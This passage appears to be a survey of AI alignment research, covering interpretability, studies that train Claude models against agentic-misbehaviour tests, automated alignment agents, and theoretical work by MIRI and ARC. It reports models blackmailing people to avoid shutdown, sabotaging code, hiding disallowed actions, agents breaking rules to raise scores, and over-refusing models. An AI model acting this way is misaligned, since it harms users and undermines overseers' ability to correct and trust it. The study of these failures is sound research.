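Tuning SAEs would not have produced this method, because no value of λ or threshold turns a list of features into a paragraph. The method was a redesign built from existing parts. Other researchers had trained models to describe activations, but only where they knew the right answer from the text, and separate work had converted text into activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues combined the two ideas and used reconstruction to avoid the need for right answers. They note that Chalnev independently developed a closely related method at about the same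 time. Subhash Kantamneni, who had led the negative study of SAE probes, was one of the new method's lead developers.

By December 2026, Anthropic's team had also shifted from mainly seeking a full account of a model's mechanisms to favouring work likely to help safety within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only the output may miss problems. Lindsey reports that a complete account has proved difficult, while translating activations into text looks tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors that use such tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

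### Were the neurons readable all along?

Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire helped find some of the original evidence for superposition, but now thinks he misread it. He blames weak tools and flaws in the network's design for the confusing neurons in the image network that gave the field its best-known examples. In a network with the same size and training data but a better architecture, he found that 99–100% of neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret.

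Cammarata makes a similar claim about language models. From early checks of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and only 2–4% remain unexplained. A neuron that looks like a mixture has often grown from one idea to a related one. For example, a neuron for the letters "iy" came to respond to "diy" and then to "do it yourself". *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises a second Goodfire study, in which removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations from a mixture-of-experts model raised its loss by only 2.9%.

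Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and his percentages depend on what counts as one job and how many weak activations the rater includes. Neurons that people can label may also be of little use in practice, as AxBench showed for SAE features, so they would need the same tests of detection, steering and auditing. If he is right, researchers spent years improving a tool for untangling networks that were mostly not tangled. Comparing SAEs with each other could not have revealed this, because researchers built every version on the assumption that the neurons needed untangling.

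## Alignment training tuned against benchmarks

Developers can evaluate alignment training by putting the model in situations designed to elicit misbehavior and counting how often it misbehaves. But users will put the model in far more situations than any test contains, so a lower count is useful only if the improvement extends to situations outside the test.

In the best-known test, a model handling a fictional company's email reads that someone is about to shut it down and that this person is having an affair. Some models threaten to reveal the affair. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of removing this behaviour and checked how far each improvement generalised.

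### Training on the test or on something else

The researchers worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4 and used three tests that tempt a model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. On average, the model took the harmful action 22% of the time.

The team first trained on scenarios similar to the test. Claude wrote tens of thousands of them, and the researchers kept about 10,000 responses in which the AI resisted the temptation. This lowered the rate only to 15%. The team then generated new responses with extra instructions in the prompt, such as to oppose deception and leave final decisions to people, and removed the instructions before training. Training on these responses, which were more likely to discuss the ethics of the situation, lowered the rate to about 3%.

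In another dataset, a user faces the dilemma and asks the AI for advice. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight. The AI gives a thoughtful answer but never has to act, whereas in the tests it acts on its own.

| Extra training data | Size (tokens) | Misbehaviour on the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Cases like the test | 30 million | 15% |
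| Cases like the test, with ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

On these tests, training on the advice works no better than training on the largest set of test-like cases, though it needs far less text. In separate audits, where an automated system looks for many kinds of misbehaviour, training on test-like cases did not reduce misbehaviour, while the model trained on advice had the best overall result of the experimental models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on test-like cases, hardly ever blackmailed anyone but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. A team that looked only at the three tests could not have known which kind of training generalised.

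Training on a test also makes the test less useful as a warning, because the score improves while the underlying problem remains. Anthropic's short account, also called *Teaching Claude Why*, reports that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed people up to 96% of the time and that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score. Haiku 4.5 was one of the two released models that Anthropic trained on cases like those in the test, so a perfect score on this test is not evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

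The advice data worked only because the answers were good. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude compared each answer with its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why, and rewrote the answer to fit. When Kutasov and colleagues left this step out, the rate of misbehaviour rose from about 1% to 19%. They found such details by trying many versions of the data and comparing scores, as in ordinary tuning. The important difference was that they scored the versions on situations unlike the training data.

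The researchers kept their three tests out of the model's training but used the scores to choose between datasets. The audits are a stricter check, though they too cover a limited set of failures. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four further failures in leading models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. Lindsey reports that Claude and other AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide actions they were not allowed to take.

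### Documents and stories about good behaviour

Kutasov and colleagues hypothesized that Claude 4 models blackmailed people because their safety training, nearly all of it ordinary chat, did not cover situations in which a model acts on its own. In those situations, the models may have fallen back on what they had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave, partly from science fiction. In support of this idea, Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

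If the hypothesis is right, changing those expectations should help even without examples of what to do in the test. The team trained a model on generated documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AIs behaving admirably, none written to resemble the tests. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. These experiments started from an earlier stage of training than those in the table, so the figures are not comparable. The documents also improved results on the audits, and the improvement survived later reinforcement learning. But that training rewarded harmless behaviour, so it was a mild test of whether the effect lasts.

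OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, reports a less encouraging result. OpenAI trained one copy of a model about the size of its o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose the right action, a second copy on documents about AIs that choose the wrong one, and a third on neither. All three then had the same training in mathematics, code and other reasoning. On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the copy trained on good examples did best and the one trained on bad examples did worst. On more realistic chat tests, these two copies did about equally well, and when the models worked as agents, all three had similar average scores.

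The amount of text does not explain why Anthropic's result was better. OpenAI used about 340 million tokens, while Kutasov and colleagues saw a clear improvement from 14 million tokens of stories. The content may matter more, since Anthropic's documents described one particular assistant's character in detail, while OpenAI's described invented AIs in a narrow range of safety scenarios. OpenAI also left out all safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, whereas Anthropic's model had some. Neither study tested which of these differences was responsible.

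### Nine agents and a weak teacher

Kutasov and colleagues chose what to try themselves. Two other Anthropic projects gave that job to AI agents, which can try many more ideas.

The first project, in April 2026, was about weak-to-strong supervision. People may one day have to train AI systems that know more than they do, and researchers imitate this problem by having a small, weak model teach a larger, stronger one. The weak model labels the training examples and gets some of them wrong. Ideally, the strong model learns what the teacher was trying to convey without copying its mistakes. Researchers measure success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

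PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score)

The best possible score is the strong model's score after training on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct labels is right 80% of the time. A student that learns from the teacher and reaches 65% has a PGR of 0.25.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a teacher model with half a billion weights and a student with four billion to predict which of two chat replies people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

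The agents had much more time for experiments. They worked for 800 hours in total, while two people working around the clock for a week would reach only 336. The people were also tuning methods from earlier papers, whereas the agents were free to propose their own. Some of the agents' ideas were quite simple. One was to train the student first on the half of the examples the teacher was most confident about, and then more gently on all of them. This gave a PGR of 0.68, about three times the human result.

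The 0.97 is also a tuned score. The agents never saw the correct labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the resulting PGR. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this made their test set more like a validation set, which researchers use to choose between methods.

The researchers therefore tried two of the agents' methods on new tasks, checking mathematical answers and computer code. They adjusted the settings but left the methods unchanged. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, where its score was about twice the human result. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. This second method relied heavily on the strong model's own guesses, which were much less accurate for code.

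The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. This method treats the teacher's label as evidence that may be wrong:

P(true label | teacher's label) ∝ P(teacher's label | true label) × P(true label)

The last term comes from the strong model's prediction before training. The other term on the right comes from an estimate of how often the teacher is wrong on similar examples. If the teacher seems unreliable on an example, the strong model's prediction gets more weight. In the production trial, the method improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The strong model's predictions on these data were too weak to correct many labels, perhaps because the researchers had obtained them in only one simple way.

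Wen and colleagues give the method tried in production a PGR of 0.78, well below the best method's 0.97. However, The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the winning method had failed in production, and Anthropic's own summary also calls it the most effective one. The trial shows that a high score on small models may not carry over to a large one, but not whether the best method would have worked.

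### Ten failures and 1,601 methods

The second project, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), had agents work on ten kinds of misbehaviour, one at a time. These included deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs). For each kind, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to read a survey of earlier research, propose methods and share their results. Each method could train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, but could not use test questions or copy answers from a stronger model. The agents proposed 1,601 methods.

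Every failure had three to five benchmarks. On each one, the researchers measured how much of the distance to a perfect score the method had covered:

share of gap closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. For example, a method that closes 80% of the gap on one benchmark and 20% on another scores √(0.8 × 0.2), or 40%. If any benchmark fails to improve, the score is zero. The researchers also rejected methods that significantly lowered the model's scores in general knowledge, mathematics or instruction following.

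The best methods closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking) of the gap. Reward hacking means exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants. For all ten failures, the agents' top method also beat the untrained model on a hidden benchmark. The methods the researchers selected for further tests still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They also helped in nearly all audits with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents new scenarios and talks to the model under test. The Petri results are the best evidence that the gains were general, because the researchers did not use Petri to choose these methods.

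The methods weakened instruction following, but the capability check did not detect this. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Every method passed because each fall was small enough, given the size of the test, to be due to chance. But a fall in all ten cases is unlikely to be due to chance.

### When a higher score stops helping

The gains would probably not have generalized if the agents had worked with a single benchmark. Chen and colleagues gave one team only one of the benchmarks for prompt injection, a failure in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the text it is processing. The team's best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two others that the team had not tuned against, it closed 2% of the gap in one case and widened the gap by 12% in the other.

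The same thing happened when three teams each tuned against a different jailbreak benchmark. Each team made good progress on its own benchmark, but the average change on benchmarks it had not used was close to zero. Using a single benchmark also made it tempting to train models that refuse too much, because a model that refuses everything never helps with a harmful request. The worst of these models answered only 6% of harmless requests.

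Even with several benchmarks, raising the score may eventually stop improving behaviour. For two failures, Chen and colleagues ranked the methods by benchmark score and used Petri to audit four from different parts of the ranking. Petri rates misbehaviour from 1 (safest) to 10.

| Method audited | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Lowest-ranked method | 8.1 | 7.8 |
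| One-tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| About halfway up | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Best method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all the improvement in audit results came by the middle of the ranking. The agents' later work raised the benchmark score but barely changed the audit results, if at all. Chen and colleagues treat this as an open question, because with only four methods per failure they cannot rule out further slow improvement. If the pattern holds, an agent could stop halfway and save much of its effort, or use that effort to look for a different kind of method.

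In longer runs, teams of 12 agents tried for a week to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour at once in larger models. The top submission for a 32-billion-weight model scored 48 but failed the check on refusing harmless requests, and the best one that passed scored 22. On a 72-billion-weight model, the agents found their best acceptable method by the third day and did not improve on it with another 112 submissions over the last 80 hours. They may have reached a local optimum, though the run cannot show whether a better design exists.

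Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 prepare training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet's best dataset, with only about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model. However, Sonnet tuned its data against this audit, so the comparison lacks the independent check that Petri provided for the small models.

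### The agents' ideas and the researchers' ideas

For most failures, the agents settled on one type of method, usually the most common one in the literature. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a published technique. For power seeking, 95% trained the model to prefer better answers over worse ones. But for jailbreaks and for concealing uncertainty, the agents switched to a different type of training about halfway through, when that type began to score better.

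Differences within these broad categories can matter a great deal. In a separate experiment on sycophancy, Chen and colleagues restricted some teams to ordinary supervised training, in which a model learns to reproduce written answers. These teams could change the data but not the training objective, and their best methods closed 4.5% and 6% of the gap. The team that reached 4.5% had tried more methods than any other. Another team, which could also train the model to match the word probabilities of a teacher copy of itself, reached 18.7%. Agents with no restriction reached 26.4%, mostly by also editing the teacher's activations to make its answers less sycophantic. Changing the objective therefore helped more than further work on the data, although the experiment covered only one type of failure, with one run for each restriction.

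To compare the agents with people, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and each researcher had up to eight hours per idea. For all seven failures, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the agents' best methods for deception closed 85% of the gap, averaged over several runs, while the average human idea closed 20%.

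This comparison has the same flaw as the example of the untuned newcomer. The researchers could not see their ideas' scores or revise the ideas, while the agents' best method came from about 150 attempts. The highest of 150 noisy scores is also likely to be somewhat too high. On three of the failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero, and a few rounds of adjustment might have fixed that. Chen and colleagues do not regard the comparison as direct.

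In a fairer test, each of the 30 human ideas went to a new team of agents, who had to implement it faithfully before changing it. Another 30 teams chose their own starting points. The two groups reached similar scores, so starting from a human idea made little difference. However, the agents could abandon a human idea after a fair try, so the result does not show how good the ideas could have become with tuning.

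The human ideas were also no more original than the agents'. An AI judge with access to the literature rated novelty from 1 to 100. The human ideas scored 36 for sycophancy and 41 for power seeking, while the agents' winning methods scored 39 and 42. Chen and colleagues then let agents test only proposals that the judge found sufficiently surprising, which raised the winners' ratings to 64 and 66. A similar rule in the speedrun had produced no improvements, but here the novel methods did at least as well on the benchmarks as the usual ones.

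For sycophancy, the novel method scored higher than the usual one on the benchmarks but did worse in the Petri audits, where it was barely better than no training. For power seeking, the two methods had similar benchmark scores, but the novel one was far safer in the audits. Tuning on the benchmarks alone would have favoured the wrong method for sycophancy and missed a large improvement for power seeking. Two cases are too few to tell how often this happens, but the power-seeking result shows that a good new method can go unrecognised even after agents have proposed and tested it.

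### Does variety help?

The two studies seem to disagree about whether agents should start with different directions. In April, Wen and colleagues gave each of nine agents a different, deliberately vague direction, such as using interpretability tools or giving some examples more weight. These agents progressed faster and scored higher than nine agents without directions, which soon concentrated on a few ideas. The undirected agents still reached almost three times the human score.

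In August, Chen and colleagues ran a similar comparison on jailbreaks. Seven teams had no human idea, seven had one that all five agents shared, and seven had a different idea for each agent. All three kinds of team did about equally well. The researchers measured variety by sorting recent methods into eight families and computing the entropy

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

where each p is the share of methods in one family. H is 0 bits if all the methods belong to one family and 3 bits if they are spread equally over eight. Teams with five different ideas started at 1.9 bits, compared with 1.5 for teams with a shared idea, but the difference disappeared within about 20 methods. Later, all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits, which is what you would get if 92% of methods came from one family and 8% from another.

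The most likely explanation is that the April directions kept the agents apart and the August ideas did not. The August result shows that a varied start has little value if the agents soon converge, but it does not show what lasting variety would achieve. The August agents may have converged partly because they started with complete methods, while the April agents started with hints they could develop in many ways. In preliminary runs for the April study, agents given specific ideas also did much worse than agents given vague directions, partly because many ideas that sounded principled did not work.

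The problems also differ in how good the existing methods were. For jailbreaks, the agents could read a survey of fairly good methods, so they lost little by staying close to the literature. In weak-to-strong supervision, most existing methods had a PGR of only about 0.2, so the agents had more to gain by looking elsewhere.

Part of the April difference may also be chance, because Wen and colleagues ran only one team of each kind, compared with seven in August. When Chen and colleagues repeated some of their other experiments, the results varied more between runs of the same set-up than between the set-ups they wanted to compare. Settling the question would require running several teams on each problem and keeping the agents on different approaches for the whole run.

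Wen and colleagues noticed another way to avoid discarding good ideas too early. A standard evolutionary search keeps high-scoring ideas and drops the rest, so it may abandon a whole approach because one training run went wrong. An agent can instead read the training record, find that the weight updates were too large, correct the setting and try again.

### Designing the measures

If agents can easily improve any score, the results depend on whether the score is a good one. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and running experiments to designing evaluations. Chen and colleagues similarly propose that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine the results. The single-benchmark experiments support this view, since the same kind of agent found either general improvements or useless ones depending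 on which tests the researchers gave it.

Some failures have no benchmark, perhaps because they are too new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build a test. The minor ones could still become dangerous in stronger models. Other failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days, so agents could not test hundreds of ideas in a weekend. In both studies, some agents tried to raise their scores by breaking the rules, and a more determined agent might do so without being caught.

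Wen and colleagues hope that weak-to-strong supervision will eventually help researchers train models to judge work that has no clear score, such as a research plan. A method could be used this way if it worked across many fields, but the mixed results on code and in production show that the April methods are not yet that general.

*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) distinguishes empirical from conceptual research. Empirical research runs experiments for a given idea of what people want from an AI system, while conceptual research works out what that aim should be and how to measure it. Cotton-Barratt considers empirical research the most obvious fit for current AI systems. A central question in the dispute between empirical and theoretical researchers is how much depends on failures nobody can yet measure.

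## Theoretical alignment research and the argument over it

Theoretical alignment researchers want to understand the most dangerous failures before anyone builds a system capable of them. The organisations best known for this work are the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Alignment Research Center (ARC), both non-profits in Berkeley, California.

### MIRI and agent foundations

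MIRI's founders started it in 2000 to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. One of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and the institute turned to alignment around 2003 (MIRI, 2024). From 2013 it focused on agent foundations, the attempt to define mathematically how an ideal machine would reason and make decisions.

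In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein set out the problems in designing a reliable agent. The agent needs a model of a world that contains the agent itself, and a rule for making decisions. It has to cope with logical uncertainty, which means not yet knowing everything that follows from what it knows. It may also have to decide whether to trust a more intelligent successor whose reasoning it can't predict in detail.

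MIRI's *Aligning advanced AI with human interests* explains why the researchers were dissatisfied with existing decision theories. Standard procedures are too vague to turn into a program, and an agent that used causal decision theory, which judges an act by what it would cause, would want to replace that theory.

A 2014 result concerns the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Suppose two programs read each other's code before playing, and each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. Each program's choice then depends on the other's, but Löb's theorem, a result in logic, resolves this circularity. By the theorem, a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. Let P be the claim that both programs cooperate. If P is provable,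 each program will find the proof and cooperate, which makes P true. The programs can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem they can prove P, and both cooperate.

MIRI's best-known result is logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016. It works like a betting market and deals with logical uncertainty, such as a mathematician's belief that a conjecture is probably true. Ordinary probability theory cannot describe that belief because it requires anyone who is certain of some axioms to be certain of all their consequences.

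1. Treat each mathematical claim as a share that pays 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The share's price is the probability of the claim.
2. Let every efficient trading program buy and sell at these prices while a theorem prover slowly settles one claim after another.
3. Choose each day's prices so that no program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum.

Suppose that 90% of claims of an easily recognised kind are true, but the market keeps pricing them at 0.5. A program that buys every such share gains an average of 0.4 per share, so its total profit grows without limit. The third step rules this out, so the prices must approach 0.9, even for claims that the theorem prover has not reached. Similarly, if nobody can find a pattern in very distant digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" must approach 0.1.

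Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an algorithm can do this. The algorithm is far too slow for practical use, and most of its guarantees concern the long run rather than the quality of the prices on any given day. Their definition of good reasoning under logical uncertainty is convincing, but it does not explain how to train or check a language model.

### What MIRI concluded

In 2017 MIRI moved its main effort to new research directions that involved much more engineering. In 2020 its director, Nate Soares, wrote that this push had "largely failed", since neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue. He was not referring to agent foundations, but in its 2024 update MIRI judged that the whole field, including its own work, had made little progress compared with what was needed. It said most alignment research either did not address the main difficulties or assumed them away.

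MIRI then made policy and public communication its priorities, to seek an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI said it had grown more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful about such an agreement. That June, MIRI announced that Garrabrant and the rest of the agent foundations team would leave and continue their work independently.

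This history shows that about ten years of agent foundations did not produce a method for aligning AI. It is weaker evidence that the approach cannot work, because so few people tried it. A commenter on the update guessed that only ten to twenty people had ever developed original approaches to the problem, many of them with similar assumptions. The commenter compared them to the physicists who searched for the ether for decades before Einstein dropped the idea of absolute rest. One MIRI staff member also disagreed with the new strategy and wanted MIRI to keep a substantial focus on research and hire more empirical researchers.

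### ARC's heuristic arguments

Paul Christiano founded ARC in 2021. Its researchers want to predict a network's behaviour from its weights, including on untested inputs. They do not expect to prove such predictions, so they use heuristic arguments. These estimate a quantity from reasonable assumptions, such as that two things are independent unless someone points out a connection.

Mike Winer of ARC gives an example from number theory. Score each whole number up to 2³⁰ as +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and estimate the average score. Someone who samples 1,000 numbers and gets a total of 40 would divide by 1,000 and estimate 0.04. This assumes that the other billion numbers resemble the sample. A heuristic argument starts from zero, because there is no evident reason for either kind to be more common, and lets each checked number count only for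 itself. The estimate is then

40 / 2³⁰ ≈ 0.00000004

which is much closer to the true average.

The distinction matters for alignment because a model may behave well on every test input but badly on one that gives it a real chance to escape control. Testers who sample its behaviour assume that the unseen cases are like the seen ones. ARC wants an estimate that doesn't rely on that assumption. Developers could then compute the probability of a catastrophe before one happens and train the model to reduce that probability.

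For several years ARC had no agreed way to tell whether it was making progress. It then adopted the goal, described in *Competing with sampling*, of estimating a network's behaviour more accurately than random sampling does with the same amount of computation. This goal is based on a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. According to the summary of a talk called *Low probability estimation*, the principle is that a method that exploits a system's structure should be able to estimate anything random sampling can, at least as well.

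ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports the main success so far, for networks with random weights that have not been trained. The task is to find a network's average output over random inputs without running the network. Take a single unit that outputs max(0, z), where z follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Its average output is

σ / √(2π) ≈ 0.40σ

and nobody has to try any inputs to work this out. ARC's algorithm does similar calculations for whole layers. It works out the averages, the correlations and the most important departures from a bell curve in one layer, then uses them to calculate those of the next.

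For a network with n units per layer and a target error of ε, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², and the new algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε² if ε is about 1/n or less. With 256 units in each of four hidden layers, the algorithm sometimes matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic operations. It did especially well on rare events. A thousand samples provide almost no information about events rarer than one in a thousand, but with similar computation the algorithm could sometimes estimate probabilities a hundred times lower to within 30%. It is often slower than sampling on a real machine because ARC has not optimised the code. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* extends the approach to other random problems, such as counting the solutions of random logical formulas.

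Trained networks are much harder, because training creates specific structure that the algorithm doesn't track. ARC's test cases include *AlgZoo*, a collection of trained networks that are tiny compared with large language models, which have many billions of weights. Some of the networks find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The largest of these that ARC more or less fully understands has 32 weights. ARC learned enough from it to build a better version by hand, which is right 99.99% of the time, compared with 98.5% for the original. Despite substantial effort, ARC still cannot explain the 95.3% accuracy of a network with 432 weights.

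Winer also acknowledges that ARC needs a way to describe the structure that training creates, and that it does not fully understand a single non-trivial example. Researchers have spent little time on real-world inputs and even less on which quantity to estimate, since nobody has a formula for good behaviour. ARC also hopes to detect when a model gets a good score for the wrong reasons, but Winer says he cannot begin to explain how this would work and does not think his colleagues can either.

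ARC's recent progress came after it adopted a measurable goal, which was to beat sampling. Its researchers say they discovered the details behind the random-network result only because they were pursuing that goal. According to ARC's website, they have since opened a public contest to improve the algorithm. The subject remains highly theoretical, but part of the work now consists of making repeated changes and measuring the results.

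### Theories that became experiments

As models have improved, researchers have begun testing other theoretical ideas in experiments. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith counts early work on debate as conceptual research and says that people can now test many hypotheses from such work.

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a judge who knows less than they do. The judge doesn't have to check a whole argument, because each debater can point to the weakest step in the other's case. Irving and colleagues showed that in an idealised version with perfect debaters, a judge could settle a much larger class of problems than by checking one system's answer alone. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues tried debate with language models that had read a story and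 judges who hadn't. Human judges answered 88% of questions correctly, compared with 60% without help, and AI judges improved from 48% to 76%.

Learning from human preferences has a more mixed origin. Christiano had written theoretical essays about AI systems that act as a person would approve. In 2017 he, Jan Leike and colleagues had people watch pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and choose the better one. The software fitted a reward r to these choices, so that a person would prefer clip A to clip B with probability

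1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

and then trained the robot to earn a high reward. It learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons. Developers later used the same method to train chat assistants. However, other machine learning researchers had been teaching software from human ratings and comparisons for years, so alignment theorists can take only part of the credit.

### Wentworth on failures that trial and error misses

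In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), John Wentworth, a theorist and sharp critic of preference learning, observes that engineers usually try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. He reasons that if this works for AI, people will probably survive, so anyone who wants to reduce the risk of extinction should mostly prepare for cases where it doesn't work.

It may fail because developers get only one attempt. If an AI system suddenly became far more capable, it would have to be safe the first time. It may also fail because problems stay hidden, even if nobody intends to hide them. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers stop reporting errors, and the software fails silently. He thinks training on human feedback has the same effect, because it removes the faults people notice and favours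 those they overlook.

A third difficulty is not knowing what to look for. Wentworth describes an AI system that designs a cheap fusion generator for home use. The design works perfectly, but nobody thinks to ask whether it could easily be turned into a bomb. His historical example is leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly. Its harm to people became clear only after decades of large-scale use, so a laboratory test of the fuel would not have found it.

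Wentworth's advice depends on his claim that people probably survive wherever trial and error can work. Christiano (2026), in *Returning to ARC*, gives a reason to doubt this. He puts the chance that existing methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman at 20–30%, but he also thinks it fairly likely that developers will lose control by badly applying methods that could have worked. To use invented numbers, if existing methods are good enough in 75 of 100 cases, developers lose control in 12 of those, and 12 of the other 25 also end in disaster, then both kinds of case contribute equally to the risk. A researcher should then work on the kind where more work would help most.

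In December 2024 Wentworth extended his criticism to the field as a whole. He compared alignment researchers to someone who looks for lost keys under a streetlamp because the light is better there. In one of his examples, Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of training an AI system to report what it believes rather than what it predicts a person would think. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard, sees that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for policy work. Bob works on debate, produces some small results, feels he is making progress, and stays. If this happens often, the field fills up with people like Bob.

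### Kidd on iterating towards new ideas

Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, replied that Wentworth was far too confident that both problems were hopeless. The theoretical objections concern the worst case. Kidd drew a comparison with the travelling salesman problem of finding the shortest route through a set of cities. Computer scientists know of no fast method that solves every instance, but they have fast methods for some restricted versions. Similarly, a proposal that fails for some conceivable AI system may work for the neural networks that people build.

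Kidd thinks Alice stopped at the first apparent obstacle. If Khan's group had accepted the objections to debate, they would never have run their experiment. Kidd also argues that new research directions often emerge while people iterate on old ones. He still wants researchers to practise inventing proposals and attacking them on paper, then turn the attacks into experiments. He thinks the field's largest new ideas have mostly come from other subjects, such as economics and evolutionary biology.

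Kidd is right that iteration can lead to new ideas. Muon came out of a contest to train a small model quickly, and one of the lead developers of Anthropic's written explanations had previously tested sparse autoencoders. But Wentworth's complaint is about which problems people choose. In Khan's debate experiment, judges answered questions about stories, and the researchers knew the answers. The experiment shows that debate is worth pursuing, but judges will need debate most when nobody knows the answer.

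### Millidge on fields without evidence

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher who has also worked in neuroscience, is sceptical of theory because of the history of other fields. He argues that fields with little new evidence tend to stall, however clever their members are. In such fields, he says, a charismatic founder makes most of the important arguments, followers fill in details, and rival schools debate for decades without settling anything. His examples include much of medicine before the twentieth century and many parts of philosophy today.

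He offers two explanations. The number of possible next steps in an argument grows exponentially, so people can't explore them all. Errors also build up without feedback from the world to correct them. For example, if each step of an argument had a 95% chance of being right, the chance that 20 steps in a row were right would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Even simple reasoning can take a very long time to occur to anyone. People had known for thousands of years that children resemble their parents and that some individuals leave more offspring than others, but nobody worked out the theory of natural selection until the nineteenth century.

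Practice has often been well ahead of theory. James Watt greatly improved the steam engine in the 1760s, and by Millidge's count at least 50 years passed before Sadi Carnot began to explain its limits. Millidge thinks a 50-year gap between the first superintelligent AI and a theory of it would probably be disastrous. He therefore wants researchers to deliberately create deception and other failures in weak models, where they can study them safely, and to build a theory from the results.

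Mathematics is an important exception to Millidge's pattern. It advances without experiments because mathematicians can check each other's proofs. His history is therefore a better argument against informal theorising than against logical induction or ARC's theorems. He also chose which stalled fields to list, and some of them may have lacked evidence because their questions were hard.

### Carlsmith on how people check research

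Unlike most people in this dispute, Carlsmith sorts research by how people can check it.

| Kind of research | How people check it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "Number-go-up" | See whether a score improved | Making a model train faster |
| Normal science | Experiments, predictions and proofs | Testing whether an audit finds a model's hidden goal |
| Conceptual research | Thinking and arguing | Deciding which future failures are most likely |

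Carlsmith counts relativity as normal science because other people could test its predictions, although Einstein needed great conceptual skill to develop it. He also counts mathematics as normal science. He thinks people are good at judging normal science and much worse at judging conceptual research, where disagreements can last for centuries.

He expects that building a safe superintelligence will require some conceptual research. He plans to automate the empirical work first, because people can tell whether it is good, and then use it to improve methods for checking the conceptual work. For example, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training, then see whether physicists from other specialties, helped by the model and some method such as debate, arrive at the same results. If a method lets people judge work they could not judge alone, they have more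 reason to trust it on philosophical questions about AI.

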